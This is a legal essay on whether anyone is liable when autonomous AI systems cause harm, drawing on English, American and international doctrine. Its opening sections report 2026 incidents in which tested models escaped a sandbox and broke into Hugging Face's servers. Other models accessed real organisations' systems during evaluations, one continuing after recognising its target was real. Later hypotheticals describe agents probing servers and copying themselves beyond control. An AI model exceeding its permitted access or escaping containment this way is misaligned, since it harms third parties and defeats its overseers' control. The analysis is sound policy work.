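# AI outputs as natural events: the liability gap for autonomous systems

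## The argument that no one is liable for what an autonomous system does

Liability is the legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying money to whoever suffered it. Courts and legislatures built its rules around human beings and the organisations they run, and autonomous AI systems fit those rules badly. Neither the makers of such a system nor its users fix its outputs in advance, and nobody can fully predict them. (An output here means anything the system produces or does, such as a sentence, a decision, a bank transfer or the movement of a robot's arm.) The law treats the system as a thing, so a victim cannot sue it. To get compensation, the victim has to find a person behind the system who is liable, and there is a serious argument that sometimes no one will be. This outcome is usually called a liability gap.

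In one well-documented case, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. It did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder was a combination of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, which was already on sale, and a more capable research model that it had never meant to release. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability, with their usual safeguards reduced, in an environment closed off from the internet. The models got out and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test.

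The harm fell on third parties. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026), the models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also got into four accounts on other online services. Hugging Face's security team had to detect and contain the intrusion, and was already working out what had happened when OpenAI got in touch.

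The case is awkward for lawyers because nobody told the models to do what they did. OpenAI wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed" and added that the incident "should never have occurred". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the models had instructions to hack, but none to leave the test environment or enter another company's servers. Philip Torr, an engineering professor at Oxford, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that the model "wasn't malicious" and was doing what its training had optimised it to do. An AI policy specialist told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing on purpose, it would likely have been a crime under US computer-fraud law.

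OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to review its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, they did, and they reached these systems without breaking out of the test environment. For the most part they treated the real systems as part of the exercise, although one model carried on after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. One victim was a security company that the model had not set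 out to attack. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

More cases followed within days. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had documented 19 actions in which Anthropic's and OpenAI's models tried to compromise real people and organisations during tests in July.

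### How liability normally works

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face by hand, a lawyer could start from the facts that the employee is a person and did something. In law, a person is anything that can hold rights and duties, sue and be sued. Human beings are natural persons, and companies are persons because legislation makes them so. Liability attaches to acts, or to omissions, which are failures to do what the law required.

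Fault comes in grades, the most serious of which is intention. A person is reckless if they know of a risk and unreasonably take it, and negligent if they fail to take reasonable care, even if they never noticed the risk.

Finally, the employee's act caused the harm. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, says causation requires that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct and that it was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of that conduct. A defendant can try to break the chain of causation by pointing to an intervening cause, an unconnected event between the conduct and the harm that would make it unjustifiable to hold the defendant responsible.

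The branch of law determines which of these elements must be proved and to what standard. Tort, the law of civil wrongs, imposes duties on people whether or not they have agreed to them, and its main remedy is compensation. Negligence is the tort that matters most for AI. The claimant must show on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not, that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person and so caused the damage. Contract law enforces promises between the people who made them, so it can help a customer whose supplier promised a working system, but it usually doesn't help anyone outside the contract. In criminal law, the state prosecutes and must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. Most offences require a state of mind such as knowledge or intent, and a conviction leads mainly to punishment.

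Two kinds of rule let a victim recover compensation from a defendant who was not careless. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness or intent, so the manufacturer of a defective kettle can owe compensation for a burn even if it took care in making the kettle. Under vicarious liability, one person is liable for another's wrong, usually an employer for a wrong an employee committed at work. Victims often use this rule to recover from a company when the person who harmed them has no money.

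### The argument in five premises

Now take the employee out and put the models back. There is still a break-in and still a victim, but the intruder is no longer a person, and whatever it was "trying" to do is no longer anybody's intention. The argument that no one is liable generalises from there:

1. Liability attaches only to persons, for their acts or omissions.
2. An AI system is not a person, so its output is not an act.
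3. What is no person's act is, in law, a natural event, like a storm or a lightning strike.
4. The loss from a natural event stays with the victim, unless some person was at fault or a strict rule applies.
5. With autonomous systems, fault is often absent or impossible to prove, and the strict rules often do not reach.

If all five hold, then in many cases the victim of an autonomous system has no one to hold liable, like someone whose roof has blown off in a storm. This conclusion is an inference from existing rules that no statute states, and California has barred defendants from pleading a version of it.

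The claim that people are liable only for what they do or fail to do is close to orthodox. According to Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts*, liability in English law falls on the person whose voluntary action or inaction caused the harm. Vicarious liability extends this slightly, since the employer need not have done anything wrong, but it still requires that some person committed a wrong.

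Hardly anyone disputes that AI systems lack legal personhood, either. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) states that no legal system recognises them as legal persons. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that they count as objects everywhere the law has ruled on the matter. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that a system that is not a person cannot commit a wrong, so the firm that runs it cannot be vicariously liable for one. Victims therefore cannot hold OpenAI liable for what its system does in the way they could for what an employee does.

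The step from "no person's act" to "natural event" is much less secure. Alexander and colleagues come nearest to stating it. They write that when an object causes harm that calls for a remedy, either responsibility traces back to a legal subject or the event is an "act of god". But they treat tracing back as the norm, and they list ways of doing it, including product liability for manufactured goods and strict liability for owned animals. A dog bite, for example, is no person's act, but it isn't treated as a natural event. On their account, an event is an act of God only when every way of tracing responsibility to a person has failed. In the five-premise argument, the event counts as natural before anyone has tried to trace responsibility.

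Labelling AI outputs natural events does less harm than it might seem, because the fourth premise has exceptions. If a gale topples a crane onto a parked car, the car's owner bears the loss only if nobody was careless and no strict liability rule applies. A contractor who left the crane unsecured is liable even though the wind knocked it over. By the same reasoning, a developer could concede nothing about its model's "acts", call the output a natural event, and still owe damages for failing to prepare for it.

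The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the fifth premise, which is partly factual and will be true of some incidents and false of others. The Hugging Face intrusion looks like a poor example of an incident in which no one was at fault. OpenAI acknowledged that an internal team had seen models reaching the internet without permission as early as late May, and that some early signals should have triggered a quicker response. It also found that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face if it had been running on those tests. This is the sort of evidence that supports a negligence claim, though a claimant would still need to establish a duty of care, causation and a kind of loss that a court will compensate.

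The argument is stronger where everyone was careful, because the injured person can then recover only under strict liability, which requires no proof of fault but has exceptions. In the United Kingdom, for example, strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act does not apply to pure software, according to the Law Gazette, a legal trade paper.

### Four ways for a victim to end up with nothing

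The Law Commission uses "liability gap" to mean that no natural or legal person is liable for the harm an AI system causes, or for its other conduct. Victims can also go uncompensated when someone is legally liable. It helps to distinguish four situations, because a solution to one often does nothing for the others.

An attribution gap arises when a rule requires a person's act or state of mind, but only the system supplied it. The Law Commission imagines a company that lets an AI system handle all its correspondence with investors, with no human checking the messages. The system learns that false statements win more business and begins to send them. In England it is an offence to make such statements knowingly or recklessly to bring about a deal. The company knew that the system was writing to investors, but it did not know of any particular falsehood. Recklessness is also hard to prove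 if the way the company trained and deployed the system made the risk seem remote. The investors have lost money because of false statements, but perhaps nobody has committed the offence.

A no-fault gap arises when everyone involved took reasonable care. The Commission's example is a household robot that passes a great many safety tests and then injures an infant while cleaning. Nobody can say why, though it may have mistaken the child for rubbish. The makers might argue that the injury was unforeseeable. The Commission doubts this would work, because even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and the exact mechanism does not have to be. The makers' better defence is that they took every reasonable precaution. If they did, they breached no duty, and the family has no claim in negligence.

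In a proof gap, someone was at fault but the victim cannot prove it. For example, a healthcare provider might use a system that diagnoses disease from scans. One firm trained the underlying model, another adapted it, and a third prepared the medical data. If the data firm was careless and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis, the patient has to show which firm was at fault and how. That means paying for expert evidence about a system that even its builders cannot fully explain, and the technical records may be trade secrets. Anthropic's disclosure involves a cruder version of the same problem, because organisations that do not know of an intrusion cannot prove who was behind it.

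A recovery gap arises if the patient manages to prove all this but the data firm has no assets or nobody can trace it. The Law Commission notes that the firms in an AI supply chain may be in many different countries. It also says that legal uncertainty can make insurance harder to get, and that without insurance, injured people may receive no help or have to depend on public money.

The Law Commission treats difficulties of proof as practical rather than strictly legal, which is fair as a matter of doctrine but doesn't help the patient. The distinction matters for reform, though. Compulsory insurance would help a patient who holds a judgment against a bankrupt firm, but not the infant's family, who cannot get a judgment against anyone unless the rule on fault changes. Some gaps may also be acceptable. As the Commission observes, much of the harm people do to one another leads to no liability,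 so the question is whether a given gap is unsatisfactory given the purpose of liability.

### The moral gap is a different problem

Philosophers use the very similar phrase "responsibility gap" for something else. In a 2004 paper on learning machines, Andreas Matthias argued that we hold a manufacturer or operator responsible for a machine because that person could predict and control what it would do. When a machine keeps changing its own behaviour through learning, nobody has enough control over it for blame to be fair, yet the harm still seems to call for someone to blame. Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap. Alexander and colleagues use their term for the difference between how people actually assign responsibility and how they believe it should be assigned.

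Porter and colleagues, drawing on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, separate four senses in which someone can be responsible: as a cause of the event, as the holder of a role with duties attached, as the person liable in law, and as the person morally answerable. Someone can easily be responsible in the legal sense without being responsible in the moral sense, or the reverse. Parliament could pass a short statute making the robot's manufacturer pay for the infant's injury. That would close the legal gap but leave Matthias's puzzle unsolved, since a manufacturer that took every precaution does not become blameworthy because it has to pay compensation. Conversely, the careless data firm deserves blame whether or not the patient can ever prove the case. So Matthias's argument, even if it is right, does not show that victims will go uncompensated.

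### Two English documents

Much of the English debate about whether these gaps are real turns on two publications, which appeared a year apart.

The Law Commission's paper, published in July 2025, expresses the greater concern of the two. The Commission describes it as deliberately high-level, intended to raise awareness and identify the areas most in need of reform, and it makes no proposals. It covers private law, criminal law and the law governing public authorities. The Commission traces possible liability gaps to AI systems' autonomy and capacity to adapt, and finds that their opacity and long supply chains make the problem worse. It says these features could create liability gaps but will not necessarily do so, which is a more hedged warning than some summaries suggest.

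The second document is the Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published on 7 July 2026. The Taskforce is part of LawtechUK, an initiative supported by the Ministry of Justice. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and one of the most senior judges in England, chairs the Taskforce. According to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), the Taskforce aims to clarify how basic principles of English law apply to new technologies. A team of six barristers wrote the Statement after a public consultation on a draft. The Statement does not bind any court, but it may carry weight because courts and practitioners have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities (Whittaker, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*).

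The Taskforce defines AI as "technology that is autonomous". HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* explains that "autonomous" means nobody determined or programmed the outputs in advance. The definition is useful to lawyers because it identifies the one feature that causes the liability problem and ignores how the technology works.

SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's conclusion that English law can deal with most AI harm without a special liability regime, because contract, negligence, product liability, misrepresentation and defamation already cover it. The Taskforce found "no conceptual reason" why the principles of negligence should not apply to AI failures, but conceded that no court appears to have applied them yet. Matthew Lavy KC, who led the drafting, gave the Law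 Gazette the practical reason: "there's a user, someone who has decided to deploy AI", and in most real examples that decision causes the harm. He called the gap over causation "more theoretical than real" because courts have dealt with hard causal questions before, notably in claims over mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos.

The two documents disagree less than their conclusions about gaps suggest. Michael Workman, the lead lawyer on the Commission's paper, is also listed in the Taskforce's expert group. The conclusions differ partly because of scope. According to LawtechUK, the Taskforce considered only non-deliberate harms under English private law, so its reassurance doesn't cover the company whose system lied to investors, which is a problem of criminal law. Lavy also stressed that the drafters deliberately avoided any opinion on what the law should be. "Largely sufficient" therefore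 means that judges have rules to apply, though those rules may well leave the victim without compensation.

The Taskforce's optimism is hard to justify when the user was careful. Lavy pointed out that someone always chose to deploy the system, so the victim has someone to sue. In negligence, though, the victim must still show that the choice, or the way the user carried it out, was careless. Lavy acknowledged that a reasonable deployment can still lead to harm, as in the Commission's household robot example. If the robot's output is like a lightning strike, the family's loss is bad luck, but if it is more like a dog bite or an exploding kettle, there is a case for making whoever put the robot into the house liable without proof of fault.

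## When the law excuses harm caused by nature, and whether an AI output qualifies

Lawyers call a natural event that excuses a defendant an act of God. The defence matters mainly under strict liability, where a defendant can be liable despite taking reasonable care. A careful defendant doesn't need it against a negligence claim, because that claim fails anyway. A developer who persuaded a court that its model's output was an act of God would therefore gain little unless strict liability applied.

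The classic strict liability rule in English law comes from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), decided by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. Water from a mill owner's reservoir had flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The judges approved the principle that a person who keeps something on their land that is likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". The owner could "perhaps" avoid liability by showing that an act of God had caused the escape.

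Lord Hobhouse was firmer in *Transco v Stockport* (2003), a House of Lords case about a leaking water pipe. He defined an act of God as an accident due to natural causes "directly and exclusively, without human intervention", which the defendant could not have prevented by any reasonable foresight or care. He added that the defence had never been the same as an absence of negligence, so a developer does not qualify merely by proving that it was careful.

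He also mentioned that damage by rats is not an act of God, citing a case from 1750. This undermines the third premise, that anything that is no person's act is legally a natural event. A rat's gnawing is no person's act, yet it doesn't excuse anyone from liability. If "natural event" just means whatever no person did, the premise is true by definition and does not settle who is liable. If it means an event that the law treats like a storm, rat damage is a counterexample.

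### Two floods

The defendant in *Nichols v Marsland* (1876) owned a series of artificial ornamental lakes that had done no damage for many years. On 18 June 1872, after exceptional rain, the dams gave way and the water carried off the county's bridges downstream. The jury found no negligence in the building or upkeep of the lakes, and that nobody could reasonably have anticipated so great a flood. The defendant won, even though the jury also found that someone who had anticipated the flood might have prevented the damage.

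The other side had argued that the water already in the lakes must have helped to break the dams. Mellish LJ, one of the judges, replied that "it is the last drop which makes the cup overflow" and that in law the flood was the sole proximate cause, meaning the only one close enough to the harm to count.

Greenock Corporation, a Scottish town council, lost a similar argument in 1917. In 1908 it had buried a stream called the West Burn in a culvert to make a children's playground, and had put a paddling pool at the culvert's mouth. Both sides agreed that these works held back about half the water that would otherwise have gone down the culvert. The area flooded in 1909 and more severely in August 1912. In the companion case, *Glasgow and South-Western Railway v Greenock Corporation*, the water ran down a road and built up behind a railway's retaining wall until the wall fell. In the main case,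 *Greenock Corporation v Caledonian Railway*, the judges accepted that the flood was extraordinarily violent, but held that such floods "must be anticipated as likely to take place from time to time", and that whoever replaces a natural channel must build a replacement that can cope with them.

Scots lawyers regard the Greenock rule as somewhat odd. Cameron (2000), in *Strict liability and the rule in Caledonian Railway Co v Greenock Corporation*, treats it as an anomalous instance of strict liability and considers whether the case actually required fault. But courts have reached much the same result through ordinary negligence. In 1936 the High Court of Australia considered a case in which a downpour heavier than any previously experienced had caused damage because of how a railway was built. The court held that the rain was not an act of God because a reasonably prudent engineer would have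 provided against it.

So a flood can be the worst on record and still be one the defendant should have planned for. The owner of the lakes had gone years without trouble, while Greenock had a flood within about a year of altering the stream. A developer who argues that no model had ever produced this exact output is like a defendant who argues that the rainfall was the heaviest on record. The argument will work only if the general kind of failure also could not reasonably have been anticipated.

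### Why an output is not weather

An AI output has trouble meeting the first two tests, regardless of whether anyone could have foreseen it. Porter and colleagues, in classifying the things for which someone might be responsible, separate the outputs of AI systems from human decisions and actions, and also from physical events in the system's operating environment, such as storms and earthquakes. It seems right to distinguish AI outputs from natural events, because people choose a model's training data, its goals and the tools it can use.

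The defence can evidently apply even when human works are involved, since the lakes in *Nichols* were artificial too. But the storm that broke those dams came from outside them. When an agent wipes a stranger's files during a routine job, the harm comes from the system the operator set running. A closer comparison would be a dam that bursts in dry weather for reasons nobody can find. Lord Hoffmann observed in *Transco* that where neither an unusual natural event nor a third party caused an escape, a court will usually infer negligence.

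The law can excuse a defendant for harm caused by outsiders as well as by nature. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), somebody deliberately blocked a wash-basin on the top floor of a building and left the tap running, which ruined stock on the floor below. The Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from parts of the Commonwealth, held that an owner with a reasonable water supply is not liable for a third person's malicious act. If a hacker hijacks a firm's agent, the firm can make a similar argument without claiming that the hack was a natural event. If there was no hacker, the firm cannot rely on either excuse.

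The mare in *Nugent v Smith* (1876) is a better match for AI than lightning. She died on a sea voyage through a combination of rough weather and her own panicked struggling. The judges explained that a carrier is not liable if cargo comes to harm through some quality in its own nature and the carrier was not at fault. Here the law does excuse someone because a thing behaved unpredictably, but the rule only protects a carrier against the cargo's owner. A hosting company might adapt it to argue against a customer whose own agent had destroyed the customer's data, but it would not give developers a defence against a stranger whom the agent had harmed.

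### Forces of nature in American law

American courts also recognise the act of God exception. In *Golden v. Amory* (1952), the highest court of Massachusetts held that strict liability for escaping water does not cover harm from an unanticipated act of God, and that a hurricane and the flood it caused qualified. The jury had found for the plaintiffs on negligence, but the court upheld judgment for the defendants because, given the extraordinary flood, there was too little evidence of carelessness or causation.

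A different American rule is more relevant to AI because it covers defendants who *were* careless. It applies when a force of nature intervenes between the carelessness and the harm. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US case law by the American Law Institute, the defendant then escapes liability only if the force was extraordinary and the harm was of a different kind from the harm whose risk made the conduct careless.

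Suppose a haulier is a week late delivering a load of fruit, and during that week an unprecedented flood destroys the warehouse where the fruit is waiting. The haulier has a good argument for being excused, because the delay was careless in that fruit rots, and flood damage is a different kind of harm. If the haulier had parked the load in a dry riverbed, the argument would fail even if the flood were just as extraordinary, because the risk of flooding is what makes parking there careless.

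Now grant, for the sake of argument, that the models' intrusion into Hugging Face was a force of nature, and an extraordinary one. If OpenAI was careless in closing off its test environment, it was careless because models with hacking skills and reduced safeguards might get out and attack someone. That is what they did. The harm was of the threatened kind, so under this rule OpenAI would remain liable even though the argument has conceded the whole analogy with nature. The rule would do more for a firm that carelessly failed to check whether its scheduling agent double-books appointments, if the agent then broke into a competitor's server. (Whether AI conduct should count as a superseding cause at all is a separate question in the law of negligence.)

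### The duty to put the fire out

A person can be liable for harm that began with a natural event. In *Goldman v Hargrave* (1966), the Privy Council held Allan Goldman, a landowner in Western Australia, liable for a fire started by lightning. On 25 February 1961, lightning struck a redgum tree on his land and started a fire in a fork 84 feet up, where nobody could reach it. Goldman cleared the ground around the tree and sprayed the area with water. The tree came down at midday on 26 February. He could have put the fire out with water that evening, or early the next morning at the latest, but he decided to let it burn itself out. On 1 March the wind rose to 20 miles per hour, the temperature reached 105 degrees Fahrenheit, and the fire revived and spread to his neighbours' properties.

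Goldman won at trial because the judge found that he had no duty to put out a fire he had not started. He lost on appeal in Australia and again in London. The judges held that an occupier who knows of a hazard to his neighbours, whether natural or man-made, has a duty to remove or reduce it if he can foresee the consequences of leaving it alone and is able to deal with it.

The case transfers to an operator and its agent without much strain:

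| Goldman's farm | An operator's agent |
|---|---|
| Lightning sets the tree alight. Goldman did nothing to cause it. | An agent on a routine job starts probing another company's servers. Nobody told it to. |
| He clears the ground and sprays it with water. | The operator notices the log entries and blocks a few addresses. |
| Once the tree is down, he could put the fire out with water. | The operator could stop the agent and cancel its passwords in minutes. |
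| He lets the fire burn itself out. | The operator lets the agent finish, hoping that the problem will end with the job. |
| Three days later the wind gets up and the fire spreads. | A software update gives the agent another way in, and it copies the company's customer records. |

The judges accepted that Goldman had acted prudently up to 26 February and held him liable for what he failed to do afterwards. Similarly, the operator might owe nothing for the first probe but a great deal for the stolen records. The duty also ends once nobody can stop the harm. Nobody could have stopped the fire by noon on 1 March, when Goldman saw that it had revived. An operator whose agent has copied itself onto machines outside the operator's control is in a similar position, and the court would then look back to the last moment when somebody could have acted.

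Goldman's lawyers tried to distinguish fires that people start from fires that nature starts. Lord Wilberforce, giving the judgment, said that the distinction lacked "any logical foundation". He also thought it unworkable, because it is often impossible to find out how a fire began, and a neighbour who had to prove a human origin would then lose however irresponsibly the occupier had behaved. Similarly, a victim will rarely be able to tell whether an AI agent misbehaved by itself or because of somebody's hidden instruction. Under Goldman's rule, the cause makes no difference once the operator knows about the danger.

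English law adopted this duty in *Leakey v National Trust* (1980), which concerned Burrow Mump, a hill in Somerset. According to *Leakey & Ors v National Trust*, the Trust had known since 1968 that soil might slip from the hill onto the houses below. Its lawyers advised that it would not be liable for natural slides, so it did nothing. After the hot summer and wet autumn of 1976, Mrs Leakey noticed a big crack in the bank above her house. She offered to pay half the cost of making it safe, but the Trust refused. A few weeks later the bank came down. The court held the Trust liable, because it had in effect relied on the fourth premise without its exception.

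Megaw LJ's judgment in *Leakey v The National Trust* lists what a court should weigh: how likely the harm was and how bad it might be, how difficult and expensive prevention would have been, and whether there was time to act after the defendant knew of the risk or should have realised it. Because the test covers risks the defendant should have realised, an AI operator can't protect itself by never reading the logs. Most of the other factors also count against operators. Stopping an agent is often quick and cheap, unlike stabilising a hillside, though it may be disruptive if a hospital or a payment system depends on the agent.

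The duty is limited in some respects. Courts consider what the defendant could afford, since the landowner has had the hazard "thrust upon him". In *Holbeck Hall Hotel Limited v Scarborough Borough Council* (2000), a landslip destroyed a hotel's lawn and made the building so unsafe that its owners had to demolish it. The council owned the land between the hotel and the sea and had foreseen some slippage, but nothing on that scale. The Court of Appeal found it not liable. An operator who knew that its agent sometimes sent duplicate emails could similarly try to argue that it had not foreseen the agent emptying somebody's bank account.

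I would not expect the forgiving part to carry over, because the operator chose to use the agent. These cases also concern occupiers of land, so a court would have to extend them by analogy, though it may not need to rely on them. If the law requires a man to deal with a fire he did not start, it would be strange to require less of a firm that installed the agent, chose its permissions and profits from its work.

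### Force majeure and autonomous weapons

International law has a broader version of the defence, called force majeure, which isn't limited to natural events. It appears in the 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, which set out when a state must answer for breaking international law. The Articles were written by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. They are not a treaty, but many of them reflect customary law, which binds states. Article 23 excuses a state if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond its control, made it materially impossible to meet its obligation. The event can be a war or an insurrection as well as an earthquake, so a state that blames an AI system would not fail simply because the cause wasn't natural.

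Two exceptions greatly limit force majeure. A state cannot rely on it if the state's own conduct caused the situation, alone or in combination with other factors, or if the state had assumed the risk of the situation occurring.

*Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict* (Albader, 2023) applies these rules to a fully autonomous weapon that malfunctions and attacks civilians. Past practice suggests that the defence is hard to establish. In 1906, French officers at firing practice on a warship accidentally killed an American on a passing ship, and France had to pay because its officers had been neglectful. By contrast, a military aircraft in unavoidable distress that accidentally releases its bombs might qualify for it.

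On Albader's analysis, the weapon fails nearly every part of the test. Malfunctions are foreseeable, partly because a semi-autonomous weapon killed and wounded several South African soldiers in 2007. The weapon is not beyond the state's control in the relevant sense, because the state chose to deploy it. Material impossibility is the one element a state might prove, for instance if it could not regain control of a hijacked weapon.

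A state cannot plead force majeure over a situation it caused itself. A tribunal used similar reasoning against Burundi, which had unilaterally expelled all Libyan nationals and so could not use the defence. Albader is more cautious about applying this bar to weapons, because it can be hard to tell whether a malfunction came from the state's conduct or from something external, and a state that merely contributed to the situation in good faith may keep the defence. Albader ultimately relies on assumption of risk. A state that deploys a weapon knowing that it might malfunction has accepted that risk, so Albader concludes that the defence must always fail on this ground.

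"Always" is too strong, because a state assumes a risk expressly, by agreement or by clear implication, and it is debatable whether deployment alone implies so much. Albader compares this to the treaty that makes states absolutely liable for damage their space objects cause on the ground, but states agreed to that liability in writing. The argument about foreseeability is also too broad. Everyone knows that weapons malfunction, but a hurricane can be force majeure even though hurricanes are just as familiar. The defence depends on how specifically the defendant had to foresee the event, and *Nichols* and *Greenock* show that courts can decide that either way. Albader also argues on policy grounds that if states could plead force majeure for autonomous weapons, nobody would answer for the harm. That is a good reason to write a rule against the defence, which Albader also recommends, but it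 is weaker evidence that the rule already exists.

### One agent, three accidents

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to clean up its cloud storage, and the agent deletes the records of another firm that shares that storage. Whether the company can avoid liability by comparing the deletion to a natural event depends on what happened before the deletion.

Suppose first that an engineer had reported the agent for deleting a folder it should not have touched, and a manager left it running. This would be like the fire in Goldman. The company knew of the danger, could foresee the result and could have stopped it, so calling the deletion a natural event would not help. The logic of Article 23 would not excuse the company either, since its own inaction contributed to the loss. Because OpenAI had early warning signs, the July intrusion is closer to this case than to a lightning strike. One could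 still dispute who at OpenAI knew what, and whether those signs pointed to an attack on an outsider.

If this agent had never misbehaved, but the industry knew that agents sometimes exceed their permissions, the company would be in Greenock's position. Running the agent many times can make that position worse. Anthropic's review found about one incident in every 47,000 test runs. That rate comes from cybersecurity tests and is weak evidence about tidying up storage, but at any similar rate, an operator that runs an agent millions of times should expect some failures. Even if the company loses the act of God defence, the other firm's negligence claim would still have to identify a reasonable precaution that the company neglected, such as keeping backups or limiting the agent's access.

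In the last and hardest version, the company tested the agent thoroughly, gave it only the access it needed and watched it closely, and nobody had seen a failure of this kind before. The deletion may not have been reasonably foreseeable, which would satisfy one of the three tests. It still fails the other two, because it had no natural origin and people built and deployed the system that caused it. If a strict liability rule applied, the company would therefore struggle to escape it by pleading an act of God. In negligence it wouldn't need a defence, because it wasn't at fault. The no-fault gap would then leave the other firm to bear the loss, as it would if lightning had destroyed the records.

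Some American scholarship accepts that an AI system can cause harm for which no one is liable. In *Nature, Nurture, or Neither*, Shrestha separates harms that come from human design, such as a flaw in the code, from harms that come from an AI system's own judgment. For the second kind, Shrestha would have courts weigh whether the manufacturer or the user had more influence on the system's decision, and then hold one, both, or neither liable. Even under this approach, courts would respond to the system's independence by examining human influence. But if they held neither party liable, the victim would be in the same position as someone harmed by a storm.

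The fourth premise therefore holds, provided its exceptions are read as widely as the courts read them. That does not settle whether the result is fair, and the judges in *Transco* disagreed about a similar question. Lord Hoffmann thought that people should generally insure their own property instead of suing over commonplace losses. Lord Hobhouse replied that insurance costs money, that some risks are uninsurable at any sensible price, and that whoever creates and controls a risk should bear it. Under his principle, no one would be liable for lightning, because nobody creates a thunderstorm, but whoever creates and controls the risk from an AI agent would be liable for the harm it causes, even if they were not careless.

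## Acts and intentions: why the system's conduct is not automatically anyone's

Under Lord Hobhouse's principle, creating and controlling a risk would be enough for liability, but most legal rules require more. A claimant or prosecutor usually has to identify something a person did, and sometimes also what that person knew or intended. The first two premises of the argument are that only persons are liable, for their acts or omissions, and that a system is not a person, so its output is not an act. On those premises, a claimant or prosecutor has nothing to identify when the output came from an autonomous system.

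The second premise can mean that the output is not the *system's* act, which hardly anyone disputes, or that it is nobody's act at all, which doesn't follow from the first reading. A letter is the act of whoever typed and signed it, even though it is not the typewriter's act. Legal rules differ a good deal on whether an AI system's output can be somebody's act in this way.

### A careless employee and a faulty tool

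Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for an employee's negligence at work, however carefully it chose, trained and supervised that employee. But the employee must be liable first. Mishcon de Reya reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce therefore concluded that the rule cannot make a firm liable for what its AI system does.

The Taskforce contrasts this with an employee who uses AI wrongfully. Whittaker, a member of its expert group, writes that the employer is then liable, as it is for anything else its staff do.

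Suppose an employee of a scaffolding firm asks an AI system how much weight a platform will bear. The answer is plainly too high, but the employee copies it onto a sign without checking, and the platform collapses under a roofer from another company. The employee was negligent, so the firm is vicariously liable. Now suppose the firm has automated the job, and the system sends its figure straight to an electronic sign. The error and the injury are the same, but no employee made a mistake. The roofer must now show that the firm itself was careless, perhaps because it never tested the system on scaffolding or had nobody checking the signs. If the firm did both properly, the roofer may get nothing.

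Replacing the employee has freed the firm from a liability that no amount of care would otherwise have removed. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *Law of Risky Agents* that people should not be able to lower their duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one. Because AI agents lack intentions, they argue, the law should hold the people and companies that use them to objective standards, which measure conduct against what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant was thinking. Their principle is attractive, but English law, as the Taskforce understands it, follows it only where a firm owes a "non-delegable" duty, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. The firm must then answer for a breach whoever or whatever does the work.

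A more radical response is to change the first premise. *Law-Following AI* (2025) observes that the law has always aimed its commands at human beings, and that animals can act but cannot break the law. The article proposes that legislatures impose legal duties directly on capable AI agents, without giving them any rights, because such agents can read laws, reason about them and try to comply. An agent that broke one of these duties would have committed a wrong, which is half of what vicarious liability requires. The agent still would not be a legal person that could be liable to the roofer, so the legislature would also have to extend the rule on employers.

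### When a chatbot speaks for a business

The law is much stricter about statements. A business can be responsible for words that no director or employee chose, if it presented them to the public as its own.

The best-known case began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on the airline's website suggested that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare retroactively. Airline staff later told Moffatt that this was not allowed. Moffatt claimed the $880 difference in fare, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability*. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided *Moffatt v Air Canada* in Moffatt's favour.

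Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" that in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The member found that the chatbot had an interactive component but was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" (Foster & Company, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*). *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Sookman, 2024) reports that the tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its site and found it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on what the chatbot said.

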